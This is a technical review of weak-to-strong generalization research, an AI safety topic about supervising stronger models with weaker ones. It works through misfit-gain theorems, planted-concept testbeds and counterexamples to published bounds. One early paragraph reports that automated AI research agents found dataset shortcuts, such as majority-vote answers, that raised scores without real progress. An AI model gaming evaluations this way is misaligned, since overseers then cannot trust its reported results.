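# Controlled testbeds with known ground truth for checking the assumptions of weak-to-strong generalization

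## Weak supervisors, strong students and assumptions that natural data cannot check

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns a task from a less capable model's labels and becomes more accurate than that model. The less capable model is called the weak supervisor and the more capable one the strong student. The supervisor can also be a keyword rule or a person. AI safety researchers study the effect because people may one day have to act as weak supervisors when training systems whose work they cannot fully judge.

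Several theories explain when the student outperforms its supervisor. They rest on assumptions about the true labelling function, the supervisor's mistakes and what the student had already learned. Nobody can measure most of these exactly on ordinary datasets, so some researchers build artificial setups where they choose the ground truth themselves and therefore know it.

### The basic experiment

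The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They first took a small model pretrained on a large general body of text and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on true labels for one task. This model, the supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of examples. Next they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the same large pretrained model on true labels. This copy's performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. All three models are scored against true labels on the same test.

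Burns and colleagues summarised each run by the "performance gap recovered", which is the student's improvement over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's improvement over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the figure is 0.5. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth.

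Scores have since risen a great deal. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude agents to work on the problem with two small open models. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the team applied one of the agents' better methods to Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. On the mathematics and coding datasets, the agents also found shortcuts that needed neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. For instance, the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. So a high score on natural data can leave the source of the improvement unclear.

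### Gain, misfit and representation

Write $y(x)$ for the true label of an input $x$, $w(x)$ for the supervisor's label and $s(x)$ for the student's prediction. The student first turns the input into a list of features $h(x)$, called its representation, and then applies a simpler function $f$ to those features to make a prediction, so $s(x) = f(h(x))$. In a language model, $h$ is usually everything up to the last layer, and $f$ is a linear function on top. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take the main difference between weak and strong models to be the quality of $h$.

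For numerical labels and squared error, with $E$ denoting the average over inputs, the two central quantities are

$$\text{gain} = E[(w-y)^2] - E[(s-y)^2], \qquad \text{misfit} = E[(s-w)^2].$$

The gain is the supervisor's error on true labels minus the student's. Weak-to-strong generalization means that it is positive. The misfit is the error that the student still makes on the supervisor's own labels after training on them. Anyone can compute the misfit without a single true label. The gain is different, as multiplying out the squares shows:

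$$\text{gain} = E[w^2] - E[s^2] - 2\,E[y\,(w-s)].$$

The first two terms are observable, but the last depends on how the true concept aligns with what the student failed to learn from its supervisor.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small example in which this last term determines whether the student improves on its supervisor. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be three independent fair coins, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The supervisor's label is $2u + z + v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so its best fit to those labels is $2u + z$, with a misfit of 1. The true concept is $\frac{1}{2}u + v$ in one world and the negative of that in another. The inputs, supervisor labels and trained student are identical in both worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. In the first world, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, a gain of $-1$. In the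 second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, a gain of $+3$.

In both worlds the concept contains $v$, which the student cannot express. If the concept used only $u$ and $z$, the last term would be zero and the gain would equal the misfit. This is a simple case of a result by Charikar and colleagues, who prove that the gain is at least the misfit when the student can express the concept and the functions the student could end up with form a convex set (any weighted average of two of them is also in the set).

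Benchmark experiments have test sets with ground-truth labels, which show whether the student improved but not which assumption made the improvement possible. The labels also contain mistakes, so a student can be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and human preference data that reappear in later benchmarks built from them. In RM-Bench, which supplied part of the test data for Wen and colleagues' chat result, some items pair a "better" answer that was forced to be brief with a detailed "worse" answer containing a planted flaw, and the brevity can do more harm than the flaw.

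### What the theories assume

**The student can express the concept.** This assumption, usually called realizability, holds when some final function on top of the student's representation reproduces the true concept exactly. Charikar and colleagues also prove a relaxed version, in which the best available final function misses the concept by an average squared distance $\varepsilon$ and the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Applying this version requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which in turn requires knowing the true concept on all inputs and the best possible final function. The strong ceiling's error is the natural substitute for $\varepsilon$, but it also reflects limited training data, imperfect optimisation and wrong labels.

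Some evidence suggests that the exact version fails when the final function is linear. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their large model's frozen features, using true labels, and got an average accuracy of 72% over a subset of tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's labels and then fitted a linear classifier with true labels, accuracy was 78%. Fine-tuning had changed the representation, so when the whole model is fine-tuned, there is no single $h$ that can be tested for whether it expresses the concept.

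**The student cannot easily copy the supervisor's errors.** Training pushes the student to imitate its supervisor, and Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this imitation should succeed and leave no gain. A gain therefore requires something that limits imitation. Li and Cai specify this requirement exactly for linear students, which inherit the part of the supervisor's error that their representation can express and filter out the rest. The supervisor's accuracy therefore tells us little about how accurate the student will be. In another of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with error 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

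Researchers need to know how much of the supervisor's error a student could copy, and computing this requires the error $w(x) - y(x)$ for every input. On natural data, they can measure how often the student and supervisor agree. Burns and colleagues found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, a sign that their students had copied some of the errors, and larger students copied fewer. But this agreement reflects what a student did after one training run, not how much it could have copied with more data or longer training.

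**Mislabelled and unlabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours.** Suppose a wrongly labelled film review has many close paraphrases that the supervisor labelled correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot reproduce the wrong label without contradicting the correct ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use this idea to explain pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on examples that the supervisor got wrong, and coverage expansion, where it is right on examples that the supervisor left unlabelled. Their condition, called expansion, considers a family of sets of examples that depends on the student, and requires every sizeable set in that family to have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

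This condition is hard to check for several reasons. Separating correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones requires true labels. A finite sample rarely contains both members of a neighbouring pair, so the observed network of neighbours may be empty even where the condition holds. Lang and colleagues therefore have to assume a procedure that generates a neighbour on demand. Checking every possible set exactly is also computationally intractable in general, so they try a number of sets and keep the lowest value found. This search can miss the worst set, which biases it towards finding the condition satisfied.

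Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, describe the connection differently. Some examples contain an easy pattern that the supervisor can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label examples with both patterns reliably, and the student learns the hard pattern from those labels. In this account, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the overlap density, which is the share of examples with both patterns. But real inputs are not divided into easy and hard parts, and both models can do well on an example whether it contains only the easy pattern or both. Shin and colleagues therefore estimate the overlap from the supervisor's confidence and the similarity between examples. An experiment that relies on this estimate tests the estimation method along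 with the theory, and if the estimate and the theory disagree, it is not obvious which is wrong.

**Pre-training has already found something relevant.** Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, quantify this assumption as the alignment $\rho = |v^\top v_*|$, where $v$ is the direction along which the pre-training data vary most and $v_*$ is the direction the true concept depends on. The alignment runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the looser assumption that pre-training has narrowed the search to a small subspace containing the right direction, without identifying the direction itself.

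For a real language model, nobody knows either direction, or whether one direction is an adequate description at all. As a stand-in, Yao and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier reads the concept off the model's features at 154 saved training stages of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly released models. This accuracy tracked the student's success closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on a harmlessness dataset. But it is also the obvious stand-in for realizability with a linear final function, so the correlation does not show which of the two assumptions explains the student's success. Burns and colleagues also worry about what they call pretraining leakage. The general text may already have contained the task, at least indirectly, which would make the student's knowledge of it unusually easy to bring out.

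These assumptions are mostly sufficient conditions, and a gain can arise without some of them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a linear student with the same features and training rule as its supervisor, no early stopping and no explicit penalty on complexity. The student can still outperform its supervisor if the number of supervisor-labelled examples is in the right range. With too few examples it misses the signal, and with too many it learns the supervisor's noise. The limited data restricts how closely the student copies its supervisor, and the student has no advantage in capability. Observing a gain is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory.

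### Testbeds and how to judge them

A testbed, in the sense used here, is an experiment in which the researcher sets at least one of three parts by construction:

- the true concept, which is then a planted concept;
- the supervisor's errors, meaning which examples it labels wrongly and in what pattern;
- the student's representation.

Together, these three parts determine the missing quantities. The concept and the representation determine $\varepsilon$, and all three parts determine how much of the errors the student can copy. The connection between right and wrong labels follows from the inputs, a definition of neighbour and knowledge of which labels are wrong, so it needs no fourth part. Setting pre-training alignment means choosing the representation, or the data that produce it, in relation to the concept.

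In a fully synthetic testbed, the experimenter generates all three parts and the inputs as well. The experimenter can therefore compute every quantity, often by formula, but it is unclear whether random vectors and linear functions behave enough like a language model for the results to matter. A semi-synthetic testbed keeps real text or a real pretrained model, and the experimenter constructs only some of the parts. This is closer to the case of interest, but the experimenter can still only estimate whatever is left natural.

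Burns and colleagues ran an early semi-synthetic experiment of this kind in an appendix, using real questions and features and making only the supervisor's errors artificial. They took the features that a mid-sized model computed for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained supervisors on only the first $k$. The student saw all the features, so it could copy any such supervisor perfectly, and it barely improved on the supervisor's labels. When they instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it did much better than the labels it had learned from.

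Three questions help in judging any such experiment.

An experiment can test a theorem only if it satisfies the theorem's premises. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee assumes squared error, a fixed representation, a convex set of final functions and a student that finds the best fit among them. Fine-tuning every layer of a language model to classify text violates several of these assumptions. The result may be worth knowing, but it would not be evidence for or against the theorem.

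If the researcher plants a concept that the student can represent and computes the exact best fit, algebra guarantees that the gain is at least the misfit, so a graph showing this confirms only that the code works. The experiment is informative about what the proof leaves undetermined, such as how far the gain falls short of the misfit when $\varepsilon$ is not zero, since the constant on the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term is unspecified.

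The SciQ comparison does well at varying one part and holding the others fixed. It changed only the pattern of errors and kept the questions, features and label accuracy the same. The series of Pythia checkpoints does this less well. The supervisor stayed the same, but each later checkpoint has a different representation, which can simultaneously change what the student can express, how easily it copies the supervisor's mistakes and how well its features line up with the task.

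## Setting the student's representation

The guarantee that Charikar and colleagues prove is mostly a claim about what the student can represent. It holds for any supervisor, however badly trained. Under squared error it gives

$$E[(s-y)^2] \le E[(w-y)^2] - E[(s-w)^2],$$

which restates that the gain is at least the misfit. Besides realizability and a convex set of final functions, this requires the student to find the function that best fits the supervisor's labels over the whole distribution of inputs.

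An experimenter who builds the student's representation can satisfy all of these conditions. The proof is short, and it shows which experimental results follow from the setup alone.

### A projection argument

We can treat each function as a point, with the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. The functions the student can produce form a region $V$. Training takes the student to the projection of the supervisor $w$ onto $V$, which is the point $s$ in $V$ closest to $w$. Realizability means that the truth $y$ lies in $V$.

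Expanding the supervisor's error around $s$ gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2\,E[(w-s)(s-y)],$$

so the guarantee holds if the last term is not negative. To check this, move the student a small fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ towards $y$. Convexity keeps it inside $V$. Since $s$ was already the closest point to $w$, the move cannot bring the student any closer:

$$E[(w-s-t(y-s))^2] \ge E[(w-s)^2].$$

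Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by $t$ leaves

$$2\,E[(w-s)(s-y)] + t\,E[(y-s)^2] \ge 0.$$

As $t$ shrinks to zero, only the first term remains, and it cannot be negative. The triangle formed by the supervisor, student and truth therefore has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By the inequality form of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

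If the final functions are linear, $V$ is a flat space with no edges. The student can also move directly away from $y$ without leaving $V$, which gives the opposite inequality. The extra term must therefore be zero, so the gain equals the misfit exactly. Li and Cai get the same equation as a special case of their formula for linear students.

The gain can exceed the misfit only if the student's fit lies on the boundary of $V$. Suppose the student can only produce $a x$ with $a$ no greater than 1, where $x$ is a standard normal input. The truth is $0.5x$ and the supervisor's label is $1.5x$. The closest the student can get to the label is $x$, which has an error of 0.25, compared with the supervisor's 1. The gain is therefore 0.75, and the misfit is 0.25.

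Researchers compared a true rule, an imperfect supervisor and a student long before the term "weak-to-strong generalization" existed. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea to work on "unrealizable rules", which the learner's class of models cannot represent. In 2006 Miyoshi and Okada analysed a case where the supervisor moves around the true rule and all three are linear perceptrons (very simple neural networks) with noisy outputs. They calculated the supervisor's error, the student's error and the disagreement between the two. This line of work found that a student can end up closer to the true rule than its supervisor.

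### One supervisor and three students

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent standard normal inputs, with

$$y = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad w = 1.5x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.6x_3.$$

The supervisor gives too little weight to both relevant inputs and some weight to an irrelevant one. Its error is $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.65$. Because the inputs are independent, a linear student with unlimited data learns the supervisor's coefficients on only the inputs it receives.

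| Inputs the student sees | Student's error | Misfit | Gain | Strong ceiling's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The student with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot express $0.6x_3$, so it avoids that part of the supervisor's error but reproduces the rest. Adding $x_3$ to its inputs makes it more capable but eliminates the gain, because it can then reproduce the supervisor's outputs exactly. The guarantee still holds in that case, but it only ensures a gain of at least zero.

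With $x_1$ alone, the student cannot express the true concept and the inequality fails. If it held, the gain would be at least 1.00, but the actual gain is −0.60. This student would do worse than the supervisor even if trained on true labels (its strong ceiling). It also has the largest misfit of the three, so anyone who used misfit to measure improvement without checking realizability would pick the worst student.

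What went wrong has a simple formula. Let $r$ be the part of the true concept that a linear student cannot express, so that the average of $r^2$ is $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,E[(w-s)\,r].$$

The gain is smaller than the misfit when the supervisor's labels contain correct information that the student cannot represent. Here $w-s$ is $0.8x_2 + 0.6x_3$ and $r$ is $x_2$, so the formula subtracts 1.60 from a misfit of 1.00, giving a gain of −0.60.

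Now suppose that the supervisor ignores $x_2$ and labels with $1.5x_1 + 0.6x_3$. The student that sees only $x_1$ is as far from realizability as before, with $\varepsilon = 1$. But because the labels have no $x_2$ term, the student's inability to represent $x_2$ does not reduce its gain over the supervisor, and gain and misfit are both 0.36. So a gain equal to the misfit does not establish that the student can express the concept.

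The formula also supplies the missing constant in Charikar and colleagues' relaxed guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a student that finds the exact best fit satisfies

$$\text{gain} \ge \text{misfit} - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \text{misfit}},$$

and this holds for any convex set of functions, not only linear ones. A positive gain is certain once the misfit exceeds $4\varepsilon$. With a finite number $n$ of labels, Charikar and colleagues' version has further error terms that shrink like $n^{-1/4}$.

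The gain can be large even when the student has learned nothing useful. If the supervisor labels every input with $100x_3$, the student that has access only to $x_1$ and $x_2$ learns to predict zero for every input, yet gain and misfit are both 10,000.

### Random networks as the true representation

Charikar and colleagues tested their theorem in a fully synthetic testbed, with neural networks in place of three variables. Each input was a list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 500. The true representation was a 5-layer network with random weights that turned these numbers into 16 features. Each task was a random linear function of the features, so the experimenters knew the true label of every input.

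The supervisor's representation was a 2-layer network and the student's an 8-layer one. Charikar and colleagues pre-trained both on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. During pre-training they supplied each task's true linear function and adjusted only the network underneath it. Then they froze both networks and drew 100 new tasks. For each one, they

1. fitted the supervisor's final linear function to 2,000 true labels;
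2. used the supervisor to label 2,000 fresh inputs;
3. fitted the student's final linear function to those labels;
4. estimated the gain and the misfit on another 2,000 inputs.

The experiment had three variants. In the first, the student received the true representation itself, which makes the concept realizable. In the second, both models used their pre-trained networks. The third skipped pre-training and made both representations by adding random noise to every weight of the true network, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student. In all three, the 100 points lay close to the line where gain equals misfit.

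Where the student had the true representation, the points had to satisfy the equation from the projection argument, because the final functions are linear and the student can represent the concept. The equation holds exactly on the student's training inputs for any fully converged fit. On fresh inputs, only sampling error and unfinished optimisation can cause deviations from it, and 2,000 noiseless labels are plenty to fit 16 weights.

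In the other two variants, the points might not have fallen near the line, because pre-training did not guarantee that the student could express the new tasks. Ten linear functions determine at most ten of the 16 feature directions. The points still fell near the line, so $E[(w-s)\,r]$ was small. Either the student could express nearly all of the concept, or the part it could not express was unrelated to what it failed to learn from the supervisor. Fitting the student's final function to true labels would have given $\varepsilon$ and shown which explanation was right, but Charikar and colleagues plotted only gain and misfit.

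Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that the 8-layer network supervised the 2-layer one and the less noisy copy of the true network supervised the noisier one. The students did worse than their supervisors by about the misfit, making the plots mirror images of the originals. They had expected this, since they reasoned that such good supervisors produce labels that are essentially true. If $w = y$, the gain is by definition minus the misfit.

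But an 8-layer network with its final function fitted to true labels is also the strong ceiling of the original run. If that network's labels were nearly true, $\varepsilon$ was small in the original run, and the student could very nearly express the concept, even though this was not guaranteed. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for small violations of realizability. It does not test violations anywhere near as large as that of the student that saw only $x_1$.

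The points also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Charikar and colleagues used the same random seed in all their synthetic experiments. Within a variant, the 100 tasks share one true network and one pair of representations, so they are 100 measurements of a single pair of models.

The run with the least pre-training data is the most informative. Charikar and colleagues reused the 2-layer supervisor and 8-layer student but pre-trained them on only 5 tasks with 250 examples each, a sixteenth of the original data, while keeping 2,000 examples in the later stages. The larger student now did worse than its supervisor because, with so little data, the simpler network had learned the better representation. The plot looked like those from the runs where the 8-layer network supervised the 2-layer one.

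This result could have gone the other way, because no algebra determines in advance which network learns better features from 1,250 examples. It supports Charikar and colleagues' view that representation quality, and not just expressive power, separates strong models from weak ones. They tried only one such setting, so the amount of data at which the roles switch remains unknown. The run also shows the danger of relying on misfit, in a less contrived setting than the three-variable example. Misfit was again a good estimate of the difference in error between student and supervisor, but this time the student was worse, which nobody could have known without true labels.

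Charikar and colleagues also deliberately broke the convexity condition by passing the output of the final linear function through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid. The theorem does not cover these students, but their gain still tracked the misfit. A plausible reason is that a smoothly curved set is nearly flat over short distances. If the student ends near the truth, the straight line between them stays close to the set, and the projection argument approximately holds. The result would then be a poor guide to students that end up far from the truth.

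### Losses for probabilities

Most weak-to-strong experiments, including those of Burns and colleagues, involve classification, where the models output probabilities and training minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the projection argument to this case.

Their extension covers a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a strictly convex function $\psi$ and measures the gap at $a$ between $\psi$ and its tangent at $b$:

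$$D_\psi(a,b) = \psi(a) - \psi(b) - \nabla\psi(b)\cdot(a-b).$$

With $\psi(a) = a^2$, this is the squared difference. Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probabilities $p$ and $q$ of a yes-or-no outcome is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the truth, which cancels in the gain. All Bregman divergences, including KL, satisfy a version of the Pythagorean inequality, so under realizability and convexity the gain is again at least the misfit.

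However, KL divergence is not symmetric, and the proof needs the student to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels minimises $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$.

A small example shows that the order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. A student must give the same probability to two equally common inputs. The supervisor gives them 0.9 and 0.5, and the true probability is 0.95 for both. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ leads the student to 0.75. Its gain in cross-entropy and its misfit are then both 0.112, whatever true probability the two inputs share. Ordinary training, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, leads to 0.70, with a misfit of 0.102 and a gain of only 0.055. The guarantee fails under ordinary training because of the order, even though the student can express the truth and the set of constant predictions is convex.

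Convexity is also harder to get in classification. The final function is usually logistic (a linear function squashed to lie between 0 and 1), and the average of two logistic functions is generally not logistic. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use a weighted average of $k$ logistic functions, which adds an error term of order $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes.

Their simulation followed Charikar and colleagues' design, with a random network as the true representation, pre-trained 2-layer and 8-layer networks, and 100 tasks with 2,000 examples at each stage. The tasks now had 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes, and the student averaged 100 logistic functions. The gain was again close to the misfit, though the results were more scattered at 100 classes.

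This result was less predictable than that of the realizable squared-error run because the student had a learned representation, the average contained a limited number of functions, and the training objective was not convex, so an optimiser could get stuck. With 100 classes and 100 functions, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is 1, compared with 0.14 for two classes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their results look much tighter than their theorem requires, and ask whether a better proof could shrink the error term. But every run combines all three departures from the ideal case, so the simulation does not separate their effects.

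Mulgund and Pabbaraju came closer to separating them on real text and images. The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the idealised theorem. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss, so the concept was evidently not realizable. They then changed only the scoring, replacing the dataset's labels with the predictions of the strong model trained on true labels. These predictions are a planted concept because the student can express them by construction. With this change, the points moved much closer to the line.

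The theorem makes this outcome likely, but the comparison is still useful. The supervisor, the student and the number of logistic functions stayed the same, so the earlier shortfall came largely from the missing realizability. Other researchers could easily repeat this check on their own data. However, the check changes what the gain means, because a student can move closer to the strong ceiling's predictions without improving by the same amount on the true labels.

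### Output distributions and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply KL divergence to regression in an unusual way. They require a model's outputs to be positive and rescale them to sum to one over all possible inputs. The outputs then form a probability distribution over inputs, and KL divergence compares two such distributions. Because the rescaling removes any difference in overall scale, a supervisor whose labels are all twice the true values counts as perfect.

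If the student minimises the divergence from itself to the supervisor, the familiar guarantee holds under realizability and convexity. If it minimises the divergence in the usual order, from the supervisor to the student, Yao, Yang and colleagues need a further condition on how the two models differ at inputs where the student is far from the truth. They note that this condition may not hold in general.

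Yao, Yang and colleagues simulate a deeper true network of 16 layers, with 2-layer and 8-layer networks as the learned representations, 20 pre-training tasks and 100 test tasks. The paper's appendix instead gives 10 pre-training tasks, and the difference matters because 20 random linear functions are enough to determine all 16 features, but 10 are not. As before, one variant gives the student the true representation, one uses pre-training and one uses noisy copies of the true network. They ran all three with both orders of the divergence, and in each case the points clustered around the line where gain equals misfit.

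For the order that the main theorem covers, algebra again determines the result for the variant with the true representation, as long as the student's outputs stay away from zero. The noisy copies are a harsher test than those of Charikar and colleagues. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for the student and 3 for the supervisor. The usual random starting weights in a network this narrow are well below 1, so the supervisor's noise would leave very little of the true network in its copy.

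The runs with the ordinary order are the most informative, since the guarantee there depends on a condition that might fail. The experimenters know the truth, the supervisor and the student in every task, so they could have computed whether the condition held, but they plotted only gain and misfit. Good agreement between the two could therefore mean that the condition was usually true or that it was not needed. The second is quite possible, because when the student has access to the true representation and ends up near the truth, the difference between gain and misfit is tiny whether or not the condition holds.

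Yao, Yang and colleagues also prove, for classification, that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, or misfit. The misfit therefore limits the student's gain as well as implying one. A similar limit holds for squared error. By the triangle inequality, the square root of the student's error is at least the square root of the supervisor's error minus the square root of the misfit. In the three-variable example, the student given $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a misfit of 0.36, so its error could not have been below 0.04, and it was actually 0.29.

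Their other result concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model that gives many cases a probability of 70% is right about 70% of them. Yao, Yang and colleagues measure calibration error as the average gap between a stated probability and the true frequency among inputs with that same stated probability, added up over the classes. They state that the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most

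$$2\sqrt{1-e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$. They tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia language models and not in their synthetic testbed.

A planted concept shows that the bound is wrong as stated. Suppose half the inputs have the true label "yes" and half have "no". The supervisor gives every input a 50% chance of "yes", which is perfectly calibrated. The student gives 51% to every true "yes" and 49% to every true "no". The disagreement $d$ between the two models is only about 0.0002, so by the bound the student's calibration error should be at most 0.03. But the answer is always "yes" when the student states 51%, and its calibration error is actually 0.98.

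The proof mistakenly substitutes each input's true probability for the true frequency among inputs with the same stated probability. The bound does hold for a different quantity, the average distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones. In the language model experiments, longer training brought the students' accuracy and calibration closer to the supervisor's. That observation doesn't depend on the proof, but the experiments could not have revealed the error, because nobody trained a student to differ from its supervisor in a way that would expose it.

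### Dropping realizability

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, criticise the misfit theorems for assuming realizability without explaining why a larger student should help, for relying on convexity, and for having vague error terms. Their own version needs neither realizability nor convexity. It averages over all the randomness in training the supervisor and the student, rather than considering a single pair.

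In their inequality, the average gain is at least the average misfit minus an explicit leftover term. For squared error, the leftover is zero if the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. The student should therefore keep only what its possible supervisors have in common. Nobody can compute this average for a real language model, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by combining several supervisors trained on separate subsets of the data. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor.

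Xu and colleagues also give a synthetic example where the leftover can be calculated. The supervisor is a linear function of $m$ inputs, each with variance $1/m$. Its weights are random, with some mean and variance $B$. The student has a fixed layer of random features and fits only the final layer, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). There are $\gamma m$ labels, with $\gamma < 1$. As the problem grows and the student becomes much wider than the supervisor, the leftover vanishes and the misfit approaches $B(1-\gamma)$. The student is then certain to beat its supervisor on average, which they take to explain why size helps.

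Xu and colleagues assume that the supervisor's average weights have a bounded total size. Since each input has variance $1/m$, the contribution of those average weights to the labels goes to zero as $m$ grows, while the random part keeps its variance $B$. In the limit, the labels are pure noise. The student outperforms the supervisor because it has too few labels to copy all of that noise and reproduces only a fraction $\gamma$ of it. Its advantage in this example comes from the supervisor's errors, which a student with $m$ or more labels could copy almost completely.

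## Setting the supervisor's errors

In Xu and colleagues' example, the student improved because it had too few labels to copy its supervisor's noise, but other errors are easier to copy. An experimenter who plants the errors can keep the supervisor's accuracy fixed and change only the pattern of its errors.

### Flips, blind spots and misleading features

A supervisor that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds with 80% accuracy might mislabel a random fifth of them. It might instead be unable to make out the birds' feet, and so have to guess when no other feature identifies the bird. Or it might call almost any bird a waterbird if there is water in the background.

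A student can average out random errors in the supervisor's labels. Suppose the two labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the supervisor flips each true label $y$ with probability $p$, whatever the photograph shows. The average label for a photograph is then $(1-2p)\,y$, which has the right sign as long as $p$ is below one half. The flips weaken the signal but don't favour any other rule. To compensate, the student needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

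A student may copy the errors caused by a supervisor's blind spot or avoid them. The supervisor's label depends only on the features it can see, so a student that sees them too can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. This happened with the artificial supervisors in Burns and colleagues' SciQ experiment. But if the student relies on the feet instead, and among birds of one kind the feet are unrelated to the features the supervisor used, then the wrong labels are random flips with respect to the feet, and the student can average them away. The outcome depends on which features the training data and the fitting method favour.

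If the supervisor systematically relies on the background, the student will usually learn to do so too, and more labels only make the pattern clearer. The student can avoid this if its representation omits the background, like the student in the three-variable example that never received $x_3$. It can also do better if its training data contain few photographs with misleading backgrounds.

### A supervisor that sees half the input

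Shin and colleagues built their theory of overlap density around a blind spot. They make three assumptions:

- every input splits into an easy block and a hard block, $x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$;
- the supervisor cannot use the hard block, so replacing that block with zeros would not change its output;
- the supervisor's error rate $e_1$ on examples with an easy pattern is far below its error rate $e_2$ on the others.

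An example can have a pattern in the easy block only, in the hard block only, or in both (an overlapping example). The supervisor's labels on hard-only examples are essentially random, with a flip rate of about one half, so the student can learn the hard pattern only from overlapping examples. Shin and colleagues conclude that the number of overlapping examples, not the size of the whole dataset, determines how well the student learns the hard pattern.

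They checked this in a fully synthetic testbed. Each block has 20 dimensions, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. They drew a mean vector $\mu$ for each block from a uniform distribution. A block with a pattern is centred on $y\mu$, and a block without one is centred on zero. Every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with variance 5. Both models are logistic regressions, and the supervisor receives zeros in place of the hard block. They fixed the numbers of easy-only and hard-only examples at 100 each and added overlapping examples five at a time.

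Shin and colleagues plot the accuracies without tabulating them, but we can calculate what good models could achieve from the Gaussian design. If the entries of $\mu$ lie between 0 and 1, the squared length of each block's mean is typically about 6.7, which gives roughly the following accuracies.

| | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervisor, using the easy block | 88% | 50% | 88% |
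| Linear student, using both blocks equally | 79% | 79% | 95% |

The student does worse than the supervisor on easy-only examples because its predictions also depend on the noise in their hard block. Its advantage over the supervisor comes mostly from the hard-only examples.

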